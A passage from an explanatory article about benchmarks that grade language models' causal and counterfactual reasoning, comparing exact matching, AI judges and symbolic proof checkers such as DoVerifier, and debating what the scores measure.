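| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cutoff are comparable | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Instrumental variable | Something close to random changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
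| Conditional exogeneity | Treatment is as good as random after adjusting for measured characteristics | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |

Difference-in-differences usually estimates the effect of treatment on the treated, so this benchmark tests a quantity from the counterfactual rung on real data.

The model chose the right design least often on the conditional exogeneity questions, but its estimates were most accurate there. In 24 of these 40 questions, all about home visits for infants, it called the study a randomised trial and listed no adjustment variables, although the reference answer adjusts for 25 variables. A nearly correct estimate is therefore weak evidence that a solver understood the design.

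But the specification score may be too harsh. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, the model's answer used the label "local average treatment effect", while the reference answer used "conditional average treatment effect". Sawarni and colleagues attribute this to confusion with the effect that an instrumental variable estimates. However, economists often describe the effect at a cutoff as local, so some of these errors may be differences in vocabulary. If graders accepted that label, at most 54% of all specifications would be right.

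Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that a question may have several defensible designs. In one study of whether sisters influence men's views on gender roles, the reference answer uses the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument. GPT-5.3 chose conditional exogeneity and named no instrument. The reference design is probably better, because a sibling's sex is close to random. But it assumes that a next-younger sister affects a man's views only by raising the share of sisters among his siblings. A grader can check whether a solver named the instrument, but not whether that assumption is true.

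### Checking formulas by proof

When a question has a precise test for correctness, software can apply that test instead of relying on a single reference answer. For example, several sets of variables may each be enough to remove confounding. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CALVER that checks each proposed set against the causal graph. It was used to choose among several answers from the same language model. On CLEAR questions that ask for any one valid answer, CALVER's choices were right 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for majority voting and AI judges. In one audited group of 21 valid choices, 11 differed from the benchmark's listed answer, so exact matching would have marked them wrong.

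He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, check formulas in a similar way. Their program, DoVerifier, has three steps:

1. It takes the formula and the causal graph from a language model's response.
2. It rewrites the formula in every way that the graph permits, using the rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules for adding, removing or exchanging observations and interventions.
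3. It accepts the formula if it finds a chain of permitted steps connecting it to the reference formula.

Under one rule of the do-calculus, P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X) if nothing connects X to Y once the arrows leaving X are deleted. Suppose X is taking a drug and Y is recovery. In a randomised trial, no connection remains after the deletion, so the two formulas are equal and a grader should accept either. If severe illness influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, a connection remains and the rule does not allow one formula to replace the other.

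He and colleagues compared three ways of grading formulas that small language models wrote for CLadder questions. The table gives the percentage accepted.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

Exact matching rejected more than a third of the Mistral formulas that DoVerifier accepted. The AI judge accepted only 66% of the formulas from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although 88% were identical to the reference, so it must have rejected many exact matches.

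These proofs depend on the graph, and He and colleagues warn that a formula can be correct under the do-calculus but invalid in practice if the graph is inaccurate. They let the language model supply its own graph, so a model that left out severity could have a wrong formula approved. Vaidya and colleagues prove that their strictest check guarantees a correct decision about an average effect if the graph and the probabilities are correct. Of the 585 attempts that got full marks on the ordinary checks, 51 were wrong, and none of those 51 passed the strictest check.

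DoVerifier also can't check a derivation of PN or PS, because a formula for either has to include the same patient's outcomes in two worlds. DoVerifier's formulas describe the outcome in only one world, under interventions and observations.

### Are these benchmarks testing counterfactuals or deduction?

One view is that these benchmarks make counterfactual answers checkable for the first time. A programmer can rerun an invented world and see exactly what changes, which no one can do with a real patient. Clarke and colleagues criticize CLadder, but they also explain why this approach is attractive. Causal reasoning has a formal theory, so a program can draw on an enormous supply of questions and calculate the answers automatically.

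On this view, starting from stated assumptions is not a weakness, since mathematicians also judge proofs by whether they follow from their premises. The conclusions can be surprising and important. In the lawsuit, for example, it followed from two sets of death rates that Mr. A would have survived without the drug. A wrong deduction is wrong whatever the real world is like, so a low score can reveal a definite fault.

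The opposing view is that the benchmarks test only deduction from assumptions chosen by the benchmark designers. CauGym's questions rule out unmentioned factors, but finding those factors is often the hardest part of a real investigation. A model could score 100% on CauGym and still never check whether sicker patients were more likely to get the drug. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* uses real data, but its key records which design the reference answer uses, so a model that made the same mistake about the world as the reference answer would get full marks.

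The second view describes more accurately what the scores measure. None of the answer keys could show that a language model had chosen the right assumptions for a case where the truth was unknown. This is a reason to interpret the scores narrowly, but they are still useful, because someone who cannot work out what follows from a known causal model will not do so reliably from a disputed one.

### A real case with no agreed model

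Some questions are too open for any answer key, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 such questions in a benchmark called WhatIfBench. The grader, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into causal links and checks whether the answer states them clearly and consistently. It also scores points such as whether the answer keeps to the premise, covers the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62%. The paper says that the score for causal links does not fully measure whether they are correct in the real world, so a clear and consistent explanation could earn a high score for its links and still be false.

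A supervisor with a specific case can often check more than this. Suppose a hospital asks a language model whether a patient's recovery depended on a drug. The model gives a probability of 0.7 that it did and cites the 80/30 trial.

The supervisor can confirm the two recovery rates in the trial's publication and repeat the calculation. This would show that 0.7 requires the independence assumption, which the model did not mention. The word "probably" is justified without it, because every value from 0.625 to 0.875 is above one half, so the supervisor can accept the conclusion without accepting the exact number. Maringgele recommends starting with the weakest assumptions and then seeing how much each stronger one narrows the range.

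Facts can also settle some disagreements about the causal model. If doctors recorded how ill the patients were before prescribing anything, the drug could not have caused the severe illness they recorded. This would rule out the answer of −12 in the severity example.

Checking whether the patient resembles the people in the trial is harder, but the supervisor can work out how much the answer depends on this. If 80% of similar patients recover with the drug and a share r recover without it, PN is at least 1 − r/0.8, which is above one half whenever r is below 40%. So the supervisor can ask the doctors whether fewer than 40% of patients like this one would have recovered untreated. They may disagree about the exact rate but agree that it is below 40%, which is enough to support "probably". If they think it could be 45%, PN could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.69, and the trial no longer shows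 that the recovery probably depended on the drug.
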